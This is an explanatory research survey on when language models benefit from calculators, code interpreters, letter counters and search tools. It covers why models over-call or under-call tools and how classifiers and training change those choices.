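Training on all the letters might fix this, though this wasn't tested in the experiment. Even then, the developer would have to prepare the data and repeat the process for each new model. Conde and colleagues point out that an ordinary program counts letters much more efficiently.

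### The token-budget argument for tools

So far the tool is a matter of cost and accuracy. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make a stronger claim, that with a limited number of tokens some computations are possible only with a tool. Their budget, B, covers the question, everything the model writes, and all tool calls and results. A method is feasible for a model M on a problem x if the model has some chance of writing a solution y that uses the method and fits the budget:

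M(y | x) > 0 and cost(y) ≤ B

A model with a tool can ignore it, so it can use any method that a model without the tool can use, but it can also use methods that the other model can't. For example, if a problem requires checking every number from 1 to n, a model with Python can write a short loop whose length barely changes with n, while a model without a tool has to write out all n checks. For any token budget, the written checks no longer fit once n is large enough, but the loop still does.

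This argument assumes that the program stays short as the problem grows, which is true of the loop but not of every problem. Another of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations, which has a million coefficients. If these are in the prompt, they use up the budget with or without a tool. The argument also assumes that a model without a tool must write down every step, but it can do some steps internally.

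Lin and Xu also prove a result about a tool that returns a random string of m bits. A model without the tool can only guess the string, with a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of success. The result has little bearing on arithmetic, because a model can work out a product without guessing.

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers tests the budget argument. Long multiplication needs 20 × 20 = 400 single-digit products. At roughly 15 tokens for each product and its carry, that is 6,000 tokens, plus perhaps 1,000 to add up the rows. With a code interpreter, the model writes 40 digits, receives up to 40 and repeats them in its answer. Even at one token per digit, this takes fewer than 200 tokens, including the rest of the call.

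With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the written steps of this method don't fit, so only the tool is feasible. In a context window of a million tokens, both fit easily, and the written steps would not exceed the window until the numbers had about 250 digits. Using the tool also takes more tokens as the numbers get longer, because the model has to copy them, although the argument assumes a constant amount. But doubling the number of digits only doubles the tokens needed for the tool, while it quadruples the written steps, so the conclusion still holds for large enough numbers.

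At 20 digits, the more practical problem is reliability, which the definition of feasibility leaves out because it requires only some chance of success. A model that gets each of the 400 products right 99.9% of the time and never checks its work has a 67% chance of getting them all right. Python multiplies whole numbers of this size exactly. BitTokens would not help because its 64-bit format holds only 15 to 17 significant digits.

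### Are tools a crutch?

Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and written reasoning "merely crutches" that keep models from learning to compute internally. A model that relies on a calculator has to recognise each calculation, write the call and wait for the result. It also can't use the result during the internal processing that comes before the call, as it could if it had computed the number there. These limits could matter in scientific work, where a model may need to weigh hundreds of numbers without stopping to call a tool for each one.

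BitTokens supports part of this view by showing that even a tiny model can learn to multiply accurately in a single pass, so language models don't have to be bad at arithmetic. But it doesn't compare models trained with and without tools, so it provides no direct evidence that tools make a model's own arithmetic worse. A model with better internal arithmetic could also still call a tool for the longest calculations.

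An experiment by Lin and Xu suggests that tools can extend what a model can do. They trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. On 15.4% of the problems, the trained model succeeded where the original model, without the tool, had failed. The reverse happened on only 1.8%. However, the original model had not had the same extra training, so the tool may not account for the whole gain. The trained model also had its interpreter during the test, so the results don't show whether its unaided arithmetic had declined.

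The need for tools would shrink if newer models could do more without written reasoning, and there are some signs of this for short calculations. In Sato's tests, GPT-5.2 without reasoning got much further through the multiplication tables before its first mistake than the older Qwen2.5-72B did. Gemini 3 scored 92.5% at the minimal setting, but it was probably still writing out some of its work, since its visible answers averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 at the high setting. The models also come from different companies and differ in size, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from newer training.

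Better unaided arithmetic would also shorten written reasoning. A model that could reliably multiply five-digit numbers in one step would need only 16 partial products for the 20-digit problem, instead of 400. It would still have to add them correctly, and a long enough calculation would still take many steps. But it might do everyday sums without a calculator or thousands of reasoning tokens.

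## When does a calculator or a spelling tool improve the answer?

A calculator helps most with pure arithmetic questions that the model often gets wrong on its own, provided the model can use the calculator properly. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with and without a calculator. On multiplication, the calculator raised five of them to nearly 100% accuracy. On word problems, six of the seven did worse when they had to use it. Fewer trials have tested tools on letter questions. These trials mostly let older models run code rather than use a letter counter, and the gains on simple questions were large.

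### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues put every question to each model under three conditions:

- no tool, where the model sees only the question
- tool required, where the harness forces a call but the model still writes the arguments
- free choice, where the model sees the tool definition and can either call the tool or answer directly

Comparing the model's answer without the tool to its answer when it is required to use the tool shows what the tool changed on that question. Letting the model choose whether to use the tool then shows whether it calls the tool where it helps.

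A model needs the tool on a question if its unaided answer isn't good enough. In arithmetic, this simply means that the answer is wrong. The utility of the tool on a question x is the score with the tool minus the score without it:

U(x) = T(x) − N(x)

Here T(x) is the model's score when it has to use the tool, N(x) is its score without it, and both lie between 0 and 1. An arithmetic answer scores either 0 or 1, so the utility is 1 if the calculator turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if the score stays the same.

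Because T(x) can't exceed 1, U(x) can't exceed 1 − N(x). A tool can't improve an answer that is already right, so over a whole test it can't raise accuracy by more than the model's unaided error rate. T(x) also can't fall below 0, so U(x) can't fall below −N(x). If a model gets 95% of questions right unaided, a tool can therefore raise its accuracy by at most 5 points but could lower it by as much as 95.

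Whether a model needs help depends only on the model and the question, but whether a tool helps also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. For example, a model that can't work out which numbers in a word problem to multiply needs help, but a calculator won't help it choose them.

Affordability is the question of whether the gain justifies the cost of the call. If there is a limit of K calls, the best policy is to spend them on the K questions with the largest positive utilities. Writing S for that set of questions, the total gain is

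Gain = Σ U(x), summed over the questions x in S.

Suppose a calculator corrects a model's answer to 347 × 286, makes no difference to 12 × 12, and makes its correct answer to a word problem wrong. The three calls have utilities of 1, 0 and −1. If the model can make only one call, it should use it on 347 × 286, and a second call would add nothing. A model that called the calculator for all three would get the same number right as one that never called it.

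### Word problems, products and squares

Wu and colleagues tested the calculator on three sets of questions:

- GSM-Hard has 1,319 school word problems with large numbers in place of the usual small ones. In one, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the model has to give the total (3,431,580).
- The chained products are 1,000 multiplications of two to seven numbers with up to four digits each, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13.
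- The large squares are 1,000 numbers of 4 to 40 digits, 22 on average, which the model has to multiply by themselves.

An answer had to match the official one exactly, apart from formatting. The table gives each model's score without the calculator and then with a required call:

| Model | Word problems | Chained products | Large squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% → 75% | 99% → 100% | 81% → 100% |
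| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% → 64% | 90% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62% → 57% | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 60% → 56% | 78% → 100% | 0% → 95% |
| Gemma3-27B | 59% → 55% | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 52% → 28% | 31% → 29% | 0% → 66% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 18% → 2% | 17% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

On multiplication, the calculator corrected nearly every wrong answer from the top five models and made almost no correct ones wrong. Its usefulness therefore depended mainly on how much a model's score could still rise. On the chained products, Gemma3-27B's score could rise by 58 points and GPT-5.5's by 1.

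The results for the squares partly reflect a 512-token output limit, which is far too low for the long multiplication of two 22-digit numbers. With a higher limit the models might have done much better, as GPT-5 did with thousands of tokens per problem in Kreitner and colleagues' tests. The calculator's utility would then be smaller, but the unaided answers would use far more tokens. GPT-5.5 got 81% of the squares right under the same limit, so it must have done much of the multiplication without writing it down.

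### Why the calculator made word problems worse

On GSM-Hard, the calculator corrected some answers and spoiled others. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 62% of the problems without the calculator, 57% with it, and 70% in at least one of the two conditions. The calculator therefore corrected about 8% of the model's answers and spoiled about 13%. For Mistral3.1-24B, it corrected about 5% and spoiled about 29%. GPT-5.5 was the only model for which the calculator corrected more answers than it spoiled, with about 4% corrected and 1% spoiled.

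In a word problem, a calculator only does the arithmetic. The model still has to turn the story into an expression, such as 2287720 + 2287720 / 2 in the robe problem. If it sets up the wrong expression, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

The order of the steps may have made this harder. In this study, the model called the calculator before writing its answer, so when the call was required, it might have had to set up the sum before writing any reasoning. Without the calculator, it could work through the story step by step. A required call may therefore have replaced reasoning that would have succeeded.

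Tests with whole programs fit this explanation. Gao and colleagues created GSM-Hard for PAL, in which a program handled every step of a problem, and accuracy rose sharply. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, later tested GPT-4o on the same set. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes to begin with, and code brought small gains. It scored 78% when given only the question, 82% when told to answer with code, and 83% when told to analyse the problem first and then write code.

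### Faulty answers in GSM-Hard

Some of the official answers in GSM-Hard make no sense. Gao and colleagues produced them by putting new numbers into the program that solved each original problem, and the new numbers don't always fit the story. *MARIO* (2024), a paper on solving math problems with a code interpreter, points to negative ages and fractional numbers of people. A model that corrects for this by rounding to a whole number of people is marked wrong. The paper recommends that researchers stop using the set until someone corrects it.

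These faults probably limit GSM-Hard scores. Chen and colleagues tried ten ways of getting GPT-4o to use text, code or both, and its GSM-Hard scores all fell between 78% and 83%. On plain multiplication, the same ten methods scored from 33% to 100%. A follow-up study, *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), reported GSM-Hard scores of 79% for OpenAI's o1 and 77% for DeepSeek R1, which both reason at length. Neither exact arithmetic nor longer reasoning raised scores much above 80%. This is only indirect evidence, because models can also fail problems that have sensible answers.

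If the ceiling is about 83%, GPT-5.5 could have gained at most about 11 points from the calculator, rather than 28, and it gained 3. GPT-4o's higher score in the older study also suggests that the 512-token limit or the strict scoring lowered the newer model's score. But errors in the official answers can't easily explain why six models did worse with the calculator, since those answers were the same in both conditions.

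### The failure of Llama 3.2

Even a calculator that works correctly can make a model much less accurate, as it did with Llama3.2-3B, the smallest model. On GSM-Hard, the calculator fixed 10 wrong answers but made 219 right ones wrong, about nine in ten of those the model had got right without it. On the chained products, it made all 166 right answers wrong and fixed none. The model got all 1,000 large squares wrong both with and without the calculator.

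The calculator worked, since other models scored 100% with it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model either failed to use the calculator properly or failed to use the result, but they don't establish which. It may have written bad expressions, ignored correct results, or both. When free to choose, it still used the calculator on 97% of the word problems and on every multiplication.

Mistral3.1-24B, a model eight times as large, also had trouble. The calculator corrected 656 of its squares, but on chained products it spoiled about 14% of the answers and corrected about 12%, which slightly lowered the score. One passage in the study's appendix mentions only one corrected square, but 656 matches the reported score. A model that can pass two long numbers to a calculator may still struggle with a chain of short ones.

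### How well the models chose

When the models had a free choice, most of them called the calculator far too often on word problems. The table compares their choices with the best possible ones:

| Model | Called on | A call would have helped on | Score with free choice | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 4% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 4% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63% | 8% | 61% | 70% |
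| Qwen3-30B-IT | 56% | 6% | 59% | 66% |
| Gemma3-27B | 94% | 8% | 56% | 67% |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 5% | 5% | 51% | 57% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97% | 1% | 2% | 19% |

The best possible score assumes knowing in advance which answers the calculator will correct, so no real system could count on reaching it. A fairer comparison is with never calling the calculator, and six of the seven models would have scored slightly or much higher that way. Only GPT-5.5 gained from having the choice, by one point. Mistral3.1-24B called the calculator at about the ideal rate but still lost a point, so it must have called it on the wrong problems.

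Unnecessary calculator calls did little harm on multiplication. GPT-5.5 used the calculator for all of the squares and for 66% of the chained products, although it got 99% of those products right unaided. It scored 100% on both tasks. The extra calls used tokens and time, but the calculator ran locally at no charge. Skipping useful calls did more harm. On the squares, Mistral3.1-24B skipped the calculator on 305 of the 656 where a call would have helped, called it on 204 where it did not help, and scored 35% instead of a possible 66%.

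Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, without describing a tool. They used three wordings, including "Do you know the answer?" The replies varied with the wording and poorly predicted what the models did next. On the word problems, GPT-5.5 rarely replied that it needed help, but it sometimes called the calculator on problems where it had replied that it didn't.

Web search can go wrong in a different way. When GPT-5.5 described people, places and other named things, about 85% of its claims were correct without search, 86% when it had to search and 85% when it could choose. The best possible choices would have given 94%. It searched on 32% of the questions, close to the ideal 39%, so the problem was mostly which questions it chose to search on. Search results can also mislead a model that would otherwise be right. Asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B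 correctly described the colour. With search, it described Coventry City Football Club instead, and its factual score fell from 1 to 0.58. A calculator doesn't return misleading results like this, so if a model does worse with one, it either wrote the wrong expression or misused the result.

### When calls are limited

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues told models the price of each web search, gave them a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions, and showed them how many searches they had left. At $50 per search, the budget would cover 200 searches. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they regularly went over the limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it. When the models had to work out the number of remaining searches themselves, none of them controlled their spending.

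For the calculator, the researchers applied the limit on calls after the model had run. They kept its earliest calls up to the limit and used its unaided answers for the remaining questions. They compared this with using a small classifier to choose which questions get a call. The classifier uses the model's internal values at the end of the question, before the model writes an answer, to predict whether the unaided answer will be wrong. The calls go to the questions where it predicts an error with the most confidence.

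For most of the open-weight models, the classifier predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the model's own statements did, and the improvement was largest in smaller models. A model's internal state can therefore contain information about its likely mistakes that the model doesn't report when asked. The internal state also seems to contain more of this information than the wording of the question does. On the web-search task about named things, choices based on the classifier scored higher for all six open-weight models than choices by a separate language model that saw only the question.

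The table below shows the scores on the chained products with calls allowed on only 20% of the questions. The last column adds 20 points to the unaided score, capped at 100%, because each call can correct at most one answer.

| Model | Model's own calls | Classifier | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemma3-27B | 53% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 82% | 90% | 98% |
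| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 91% | 100% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B would have called the calculator on nearly every question, so the limit kept only its earliest calls, which helped about as much as random calls would have. The model got 58% of the products wrong unaided, so random calls on 20% of them would correct about 12% of the answers and raise the score from 42% to 54%. When the classifier chose the questions, nearly every call corrected a wrong answer. Both results held with a limit of 40%, where the score was 82% with the classifier and 66% with the model's own calls.

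The classifier was less useful when calls were not limited. It sent only 4% of the products to the calculator for GPT-OSS-120B, which then scored 91%. Without the classifier, the model used the calculator on 61% and scored 100%. If calls use few resources and almost never do harm, it is safer to make too many than too few.

On word problems, the classifier mostly returned models to about the scores they would have had without a calculator. For Gemma3-27B, it cut the share of problems with a calculator call from 94% to 29% and raised the score from 56% to 59%, the same as the unaided score. For Mistral3.1-24B, it raised the share of problems with a call from 5% to 43%, and the score fell from 51% to 43%. The classifier predicts which answers are likely to be wrong, but this model often couldn't use the calculator to correct them.

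Predicting directly whether a tool call will improve the answer would avoid this problem, but it is harder. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to do this on the web-search tasks and got small, inconsistent improvements. The model's internal state before the call can indicate whether it knows the answer, but contains much less information about what the tool will return or whether the model will use the result well.

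The classifier needs access to the model's internal values, so it doesn't work with closed models such as GPT-5.5. It also needs similar questions with known answers to train on. For plain multiplication, a simple rule based on the number of digits might work nearly as well.

### Tools on letter questions

Few controlled experiments have tested tools on letter questions, and those below test code rather than a single-purpose letter counter. In the clearest, from 2024, Chen and colleagues asked models how often a letter occurs in a long word, such as the r's in "strawberry", and at which positions. Each task had more than 300 trials.

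| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 24% | 7% |
| Told to answer in text | 71% | 78% |
| Told to answer with code | 100% | 100% |
| Code interpreter, model decides | 89% | 87% |

Having to find positions seems to make the task much harder than counting alone. GPT-4o got most of the letter counts right in Uzan and Pinter's tests, although the strings were short.

The instruction to answer in text made a large difference without any tool. Code raised GPT-4o's score by 76 points over the bare question, but by only 29 over the text instruction. Comparing a tool only with the bare question can therefore overstate its benefit by including gains that a better prompt would also bring.

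When GPT-4o could choose whether to run code, it did so on about 90% of the questions and got 93% of those right. It got only half of the rest right. The gap was larger for multiplication, where it was right every time it ran code and wrong on about 70% of the problems where it didn't. Most of those errors were on medium-sized problems, because it answered the easy ones correctly without code and used code for the hardest.

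In *CodeSteer*, Chen and colleagues repeated the letter task with newly generated questions, which were apparently harder. GPT-4o scored 12% when given only the question and 11% with written reasoning. Two models built to reason at length, o1 and DeepSeek R1, scored 61% and 52% without code. GPT-4o with code scored 100% again, so on this task it outperformed stronger models that had no tool.

Code helped less with letter tasks that were harder to program. On inserting text into strings, GPT-4o scored 6% from the question alone and 100% with code. On deleting and modifying parts of strings, it went from 4% to 64%. The gap between multiplication and word problems is similar, because a computer can easily do the exact steps once the model has described them correctly.

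*StringLLM* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) covered a much wider range, with 1,511 string tasks such as taking every fourth character up to a given position. GPT-4o averaged 45% with plain instructions, 49% with step-by-step reasoning and 62% when told to answer with a program. People who wrote Python for the same tasks scored 98%. It is unclear whether an interpreter ran the models' programs or the models worked out the output themselves, so the 62% may understate what a tool can do. The gain from using a program was much smaller on random strings full of punctuation and special characters (44% to 49%) than on ordinary text in many languages (43% to 69%), perhaps partly because such strings are awkward to copy into a program.

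*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) examined analogies between strings of letters in a reordered alphabet. A puzzle might require finding the letter two places further on in the new order. GPT-4 wrote code only to convert letters into their positions and did the rest of the puzzle itself. The paper attributes the models' earlier failures on these puzzles to trouble with counting, not to an inability to see the analogy.

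### From calculators to letter counters

If code helped only because writing a program makes a model think more clearly, we could infer little about spelling from the calculator results. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of writing a program from the effect of running it. They tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 40 kinds of task, from arithmetic and sorting to string operations. The models either reasoned in words, wrote a program and worked out its output themselves, or had Python run the program they had written.

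Models got the right answer 17.2% of the time when they reasoned in words and 17.4% when they worked through programs themselves. When Python ran the same programs, accuracy rose to 48.8%. Python was right where the model was wrong in 33.1% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.6%. The gain came almost entirely from running the code exactly, and it grew as the problems got harder.

A letter counter also runs exact code, so it should correct wrong counts much as a calculator corrects wrong products. For counting letters, it may even be more reliable than a Python interpreter. Python still gave a wrong answer more than half the time in Tong and colleagues' test, mostly because the programs it ran were incorrect. With a letter counter, the program is already written and the model supplies only a word and a letter.

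But the tool has to do all of the exact work. A tool that returns only a count wouldn't answer Chen and colleagues' question about positions. If the letter question is part of a larger task, such as finding all the words in a poem with exactly two r's, the model still has to pick out the words, call the tool for each and combine the results. Results on the word problems suggest that many models would make mistakes in these steps. A very small model might do worse with a letter counter than without one, as Llama3.2-3B did with the calculator.

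How much a tool can help also depends on the question. In Conde and colleagues' test of counting r's, a perfect counter could have added only about 15 points to GPT-4o's score, and it could add less for models that rarely miscount ordinary words. The possible gain is much larger for edit distance. In Larni and colleagues' tests, an exact tool could have added at least 57 points for seven of the eight models, if they had used it correctly.

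## Why do models call a tool too often or too rarely?

Language models sometimes over-call a tool, using it when it brings no gain, partly because their training usually doesn't penalize calls. They also under-call, skipping a tool that would have helped, partly because they get no warning that the sum they are about to write is wrong. Wu and colleagues found both errors with their calculator. A model's internal values often contain good clues about whether it needs a tool, but its calls match those clues only loosely. Extra training and changes to the prompt can make calls rarer or more frequent, but reducing one error often increases the other.

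### A test on easy and hard questions

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the grade-school math set that Gao and colleagues used for PAL. Each model first answered every problem eight times without a tool. Problems it got right at least half the time counted as easy for that model, and the rest as hard. The model then answered every problem eight more times with the option of using a Python interpreter.

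| Models | Easy, no tool | Easy, tool available | Hard, no tool | Hard, tool available | Calls per easy question | Calls per hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | 93.2% | 86.4% | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Four models trained to reason with tools | 93.2% | 89.9% | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Six general open-weight models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 | 0.93 |

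The leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gained a lot on hard questions and lost some accuracy on easy ones. They made about as many calls on both, although a model that called only when it needed help would make far more on the hard ones. Zeng and colleagues conclude that needless calls fill the context with text that disrupts the model's reasoning. Llama3.2-3B had the worst result, falling from 88.6% to 39.4% on easy questions and also doing worse on hard ones. It did badly with Wu and colleagues' calculator too, so it probably can't use tools well enough to benefit from them.

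### How sorting affects the scores

Some of these losses and gains would have appeared even without a tool. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right half the time. In eight tries, it has a 36% chance of scoring below 50%, which puts the problem in the hard group. Its average score in those cases is 31%. Its expected score on the next eight tries is still 50%, so it seems to improve by 19 points although nothing has changed. If the problem lands in the easy group instead, the model's average score is 61%, and its next score will tend to be lower.

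A second unaided run would have measured this drift, but Zeng and colleagues describe none. The eight tries that sort the questions also provide the score without a tool. Scores for the whole test avoid the problem, because every question counts whichever group it is in. Combining the group scores with the group sizes gives these totals:

| Model | Hard questions | Whole test, no tool | Whole test, tool available |
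|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 114 | 89.2% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 182 | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 196 | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 959 | 36.4% | 69.7% |

Five of the six models did worse overall when they had the interpreter, and sorting questions into easy and hard doesn't explain that loss. Sorting can account for only a little of the drop on easy questions, because there are so many of them. If GPT-5.2's score on its 59 hard questions had risen by 20 points on a second unaided run, its score on the 1,260 easy ones would have had to fall by only about 1 point to keep its overall score the same. With the interpreter, its score on the easy questions fell by 4.3 points. Sorting matters more in the small hard group. It alone could explain GPT-5.2's gain there, from 11% to 17%, but Gemini's gain, from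 12% to 63%, is much too large for that.

Claude's result looks like an error. Its unaided score of 36% is far below the 65.6% that Codex reached on GSM8K in 2022, so the test may have misread many of its answers. Without Claude, the leading models' average falls from 97.6% to 89.1% on easy questions and rises from 15.0% to 41.5% on hard ones.

It is less certain that the calls themselves caused the loss. GPT-5.2 made only one call per ten easy questions, so if calls caused its whole 4.3-point drop, they must have made about four in ten of the answers that used them wrong. Offering a tool also changes the prompt, which may have lowered scores on questions where the model never called it.

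Sorting the problems has little effect on the call counts, since they don't compare a score with an earlier one. It also has little effect on another experiment by Zeng and colleagues, in which models answered each problem 1,024 times without a tool. With that many tries, the typical error in a problem's score is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so few problems end up in the wrong group. The tool helped Qwen3-8B most on problems it got right 20% to 40% of the time unaided, and made it worse on problems it got right more than about 80% of the time. This result is better evidence than the split into easy and hard that the same tool can help on one question and hurt on another.

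### Misjudging the chance of being right

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes of over-calling, which they explain with a simple rule. A call is worth making if

P(tool) − P(alone) > (λ / R) × (C(tool) − C(alone)).

The left side is how much the tool raises the probability of a right answer. On the right, R is the value of a right answer, C is the cost of each way of answering, and λ is how much cost matters.

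Suppose a model gets a certain sum right 95% of the time alone and 97% of the time with a calculator, and a call is worth making only if it adds more than 3 points of accuracy. The calculator adds only 2, so the model should answer directly. But if the model acts as though its own accuracy were 70%, the gain appears to be 27 points and it makes the call. Zeng and colleagues argue that models underestimate their own accuracy in this way and also overestimate that of tools.

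Their evidence is that calls don't become rarer as unaided accuracy rises. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without help. Qwen3-8B and Gemini also often made no call on problems they solved less than 20% of the time without help. The rule can explain these missing calls too, if the models overestimate their chance of solving those problems unaided.

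However, the experiment measures only the model's tool calls, not its estimates of its chances of success. A model that called the tool out of habit, without estimating those chances, would produce much the same pattern.

To correct the supposed misjudgement, Zeng and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to the same GSM8K training problems, one with about one call or none and the other with many. They then used preference training, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred solution in each pair. On a mix of GSM8K and competition problems, the training cut calls by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python, and raised its accuracy by about 3 points. For Qwen3-8B, it cut calls by only 22.7% and raised accuracy by about 1 point. Because the preferred solution always has fewer calls, this training cannot directly teach a model to make calls it tends to skip.

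### Training with free calls

The other proposed cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice problems and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, calls carry no penalty and λ in the rule above is zero. A call is then worth making even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only a hundredth of a point.

When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on competition mathematics. Hard problems may need many calls, so the increase alone doesn't show waste. Continuing the training with a penalty for calls gives better evidence. A right answer earned 1 point minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer lost 1 point. A right answer after four calls earned 0.8, far more than a wrong answer with none. With this penalty, a single call is worth making if it raises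 the chance of a right answer by about 2.5 percentage points, or less on harder problems.

Across GSM8K and two years of the AIME math competition, the new reward cut the 7B model's calls by 66.7%, from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For the 32B model, calls fell by 60.7% and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. On GSM8K alone, the 7B model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 0.3 and still got 92% right, so most of its calls on these grade-school problems were unnecessary.

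If training doesn't penalize tool calls, that explains why a model makes useless ones, but not why it makes calls that lower its accuracy, because a reward for right answers should discourage those. Perhaps a habit that helps on hard training problems carries over to easy ones. The same training can also help a model that calls tools too rarely, since it rewards any call that leads to a right answer. Too large a penalty on calls would make such a model worse.

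### Skipping a calculator that would help

Under-calling is harder to notice because a skipped call leaves no trace, only a wrong answer that looks like any other. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured it on 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to long chains of operations. They counted a model as needing the calculator on a problem if it made at least one mistake in ten unaided tries. Then they offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it. All figures are shares of the 4,000 problems:

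| Model | Calculator needed | Needed but not used | Used but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 3.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6% | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1% | 39.0% | 15.0% |

Qwen3-8B mostly over-called, while the other models under-called more than they over-called. Llama-3.1-8B skipped the calculator on about three-quarters of the problems where it needed one. Some of those skipped calls would have made no difference, because a problem counts as needing the calculator even if the model gets it wrong only once in ten tries. With five tries instead of ten, the average share of problems needing the calculator falls from 32.0% to 26.2%.

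Whether a model calls a tool too often or too rarely also depends on the task. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions for which the tool was a search engine, the two Qwen models reversed their tendencies. Qwen3-8B skipped more necessary searches than it made unnecessary ones, and Qwen3-4B did the reverse. A general setting that makes a model call tools more or less often would therefore improve its tool use on one kind of question and worsen it on another.

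The model often has to choose whether to call a tool before it has written any digits. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it always wrote the most likely token, so it called the tool only if the token that opens a call was the most likely first token. Otherwise it went straight to an answer. A problem like 867 × 671 is short enough that the model may answer it directly, and a wrong digit in the product looks as plausible as the right one. Nothing therefore prompts a model that is confident in a wrong answer to call the calculator, before or after writing it.

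### Clues the model doesn't act on

Cheng and colleagues found that models' internal values contain a fair amount of information about which problems the models will fail, which is evidence against the idea that the models misjudge their abilities. They trained one classifier to predict from those values whether a model needed the calculator, and another to predict whether the model would call it. In most mismatches between need and use in the two models they traced, the first classifier was right about the need but the model did the opposite. In many mismatches, that classifier was very confident.

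Each classifier finds a direction in the model's internal values, one from "not needed" to "needed", the other from "no call" to "call". If the model based its decision to call on need, these directions should roughly align. In the last layers, where the model chooses its next token, they were nearly at right angles, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. Pushing the internal values along the "call" direction corrected at least 94.5% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic in two models, so this direction influences the decision. There is no such test for the "needed" direction, so the model may never use that information.

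In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report similar results on a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, looking up facts and working out what a program prints. Given one task that a model could do unaided and one that it couldn't, their classifier ranked the pair correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

"Know" may be too strong a word here, because long expressions are harder than short ones and a classifier could do well on arithmetic just by detecting length. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker signal on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained one classifier on the model's own failures and another only on whether tasks were easy or hard. At a similar number of tool calls, the first led to 84.8% accuracy and the second to 82.2%. The difference is small, and they acknowledge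 that the first classifier may still rely on surface cues such as length.

Sun and colleagues use the classifier to choose the first sentence of the reply, which says either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. Across six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 79.5% to 69.7% and Llama-3.3-70B rising from 83.1% to 88.3%. On tasks with three linked steps, where Llama-3.3-70B had called tools too rarely, the method raised its calls from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%.

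Cheng and colleagues control the call more strictly, by forcing or blocking the token that opens it. On new arithmetic problems, the share of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report how many more answers were right. Outside developers who use closed models can't use either method, or Wu and colleagues' classifier.

Asking the model whether it needs a tool works much less well. When Cheng and colleagues asked this as a yes-or-no question on arithmetic problems, the answers had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.23 with actual need. On 18% to 49% of the problems, asking also changed whether the model went on to call the calculator. In Sun and colleagues' tests, telling Llama-3.3-70B to start by reasoning about whether it needed a tool cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but never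 produced a valid call.

### Training on worked examples

A model can also learn from examples that show when to call a tool and why. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o break problems into steps, mark which steps needed a tool and write a reason for each choice. They then fine-tuned several models on these examples. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.53 calls per problem to 0.76, while its accuracy barely changed (83.2% to 83.4%). It still used tools needlessly on 38% of the problems, down from 66%. One remaining error was running code to compute 30 × 40 / 2, with the stated reason of ensuring accuracy.

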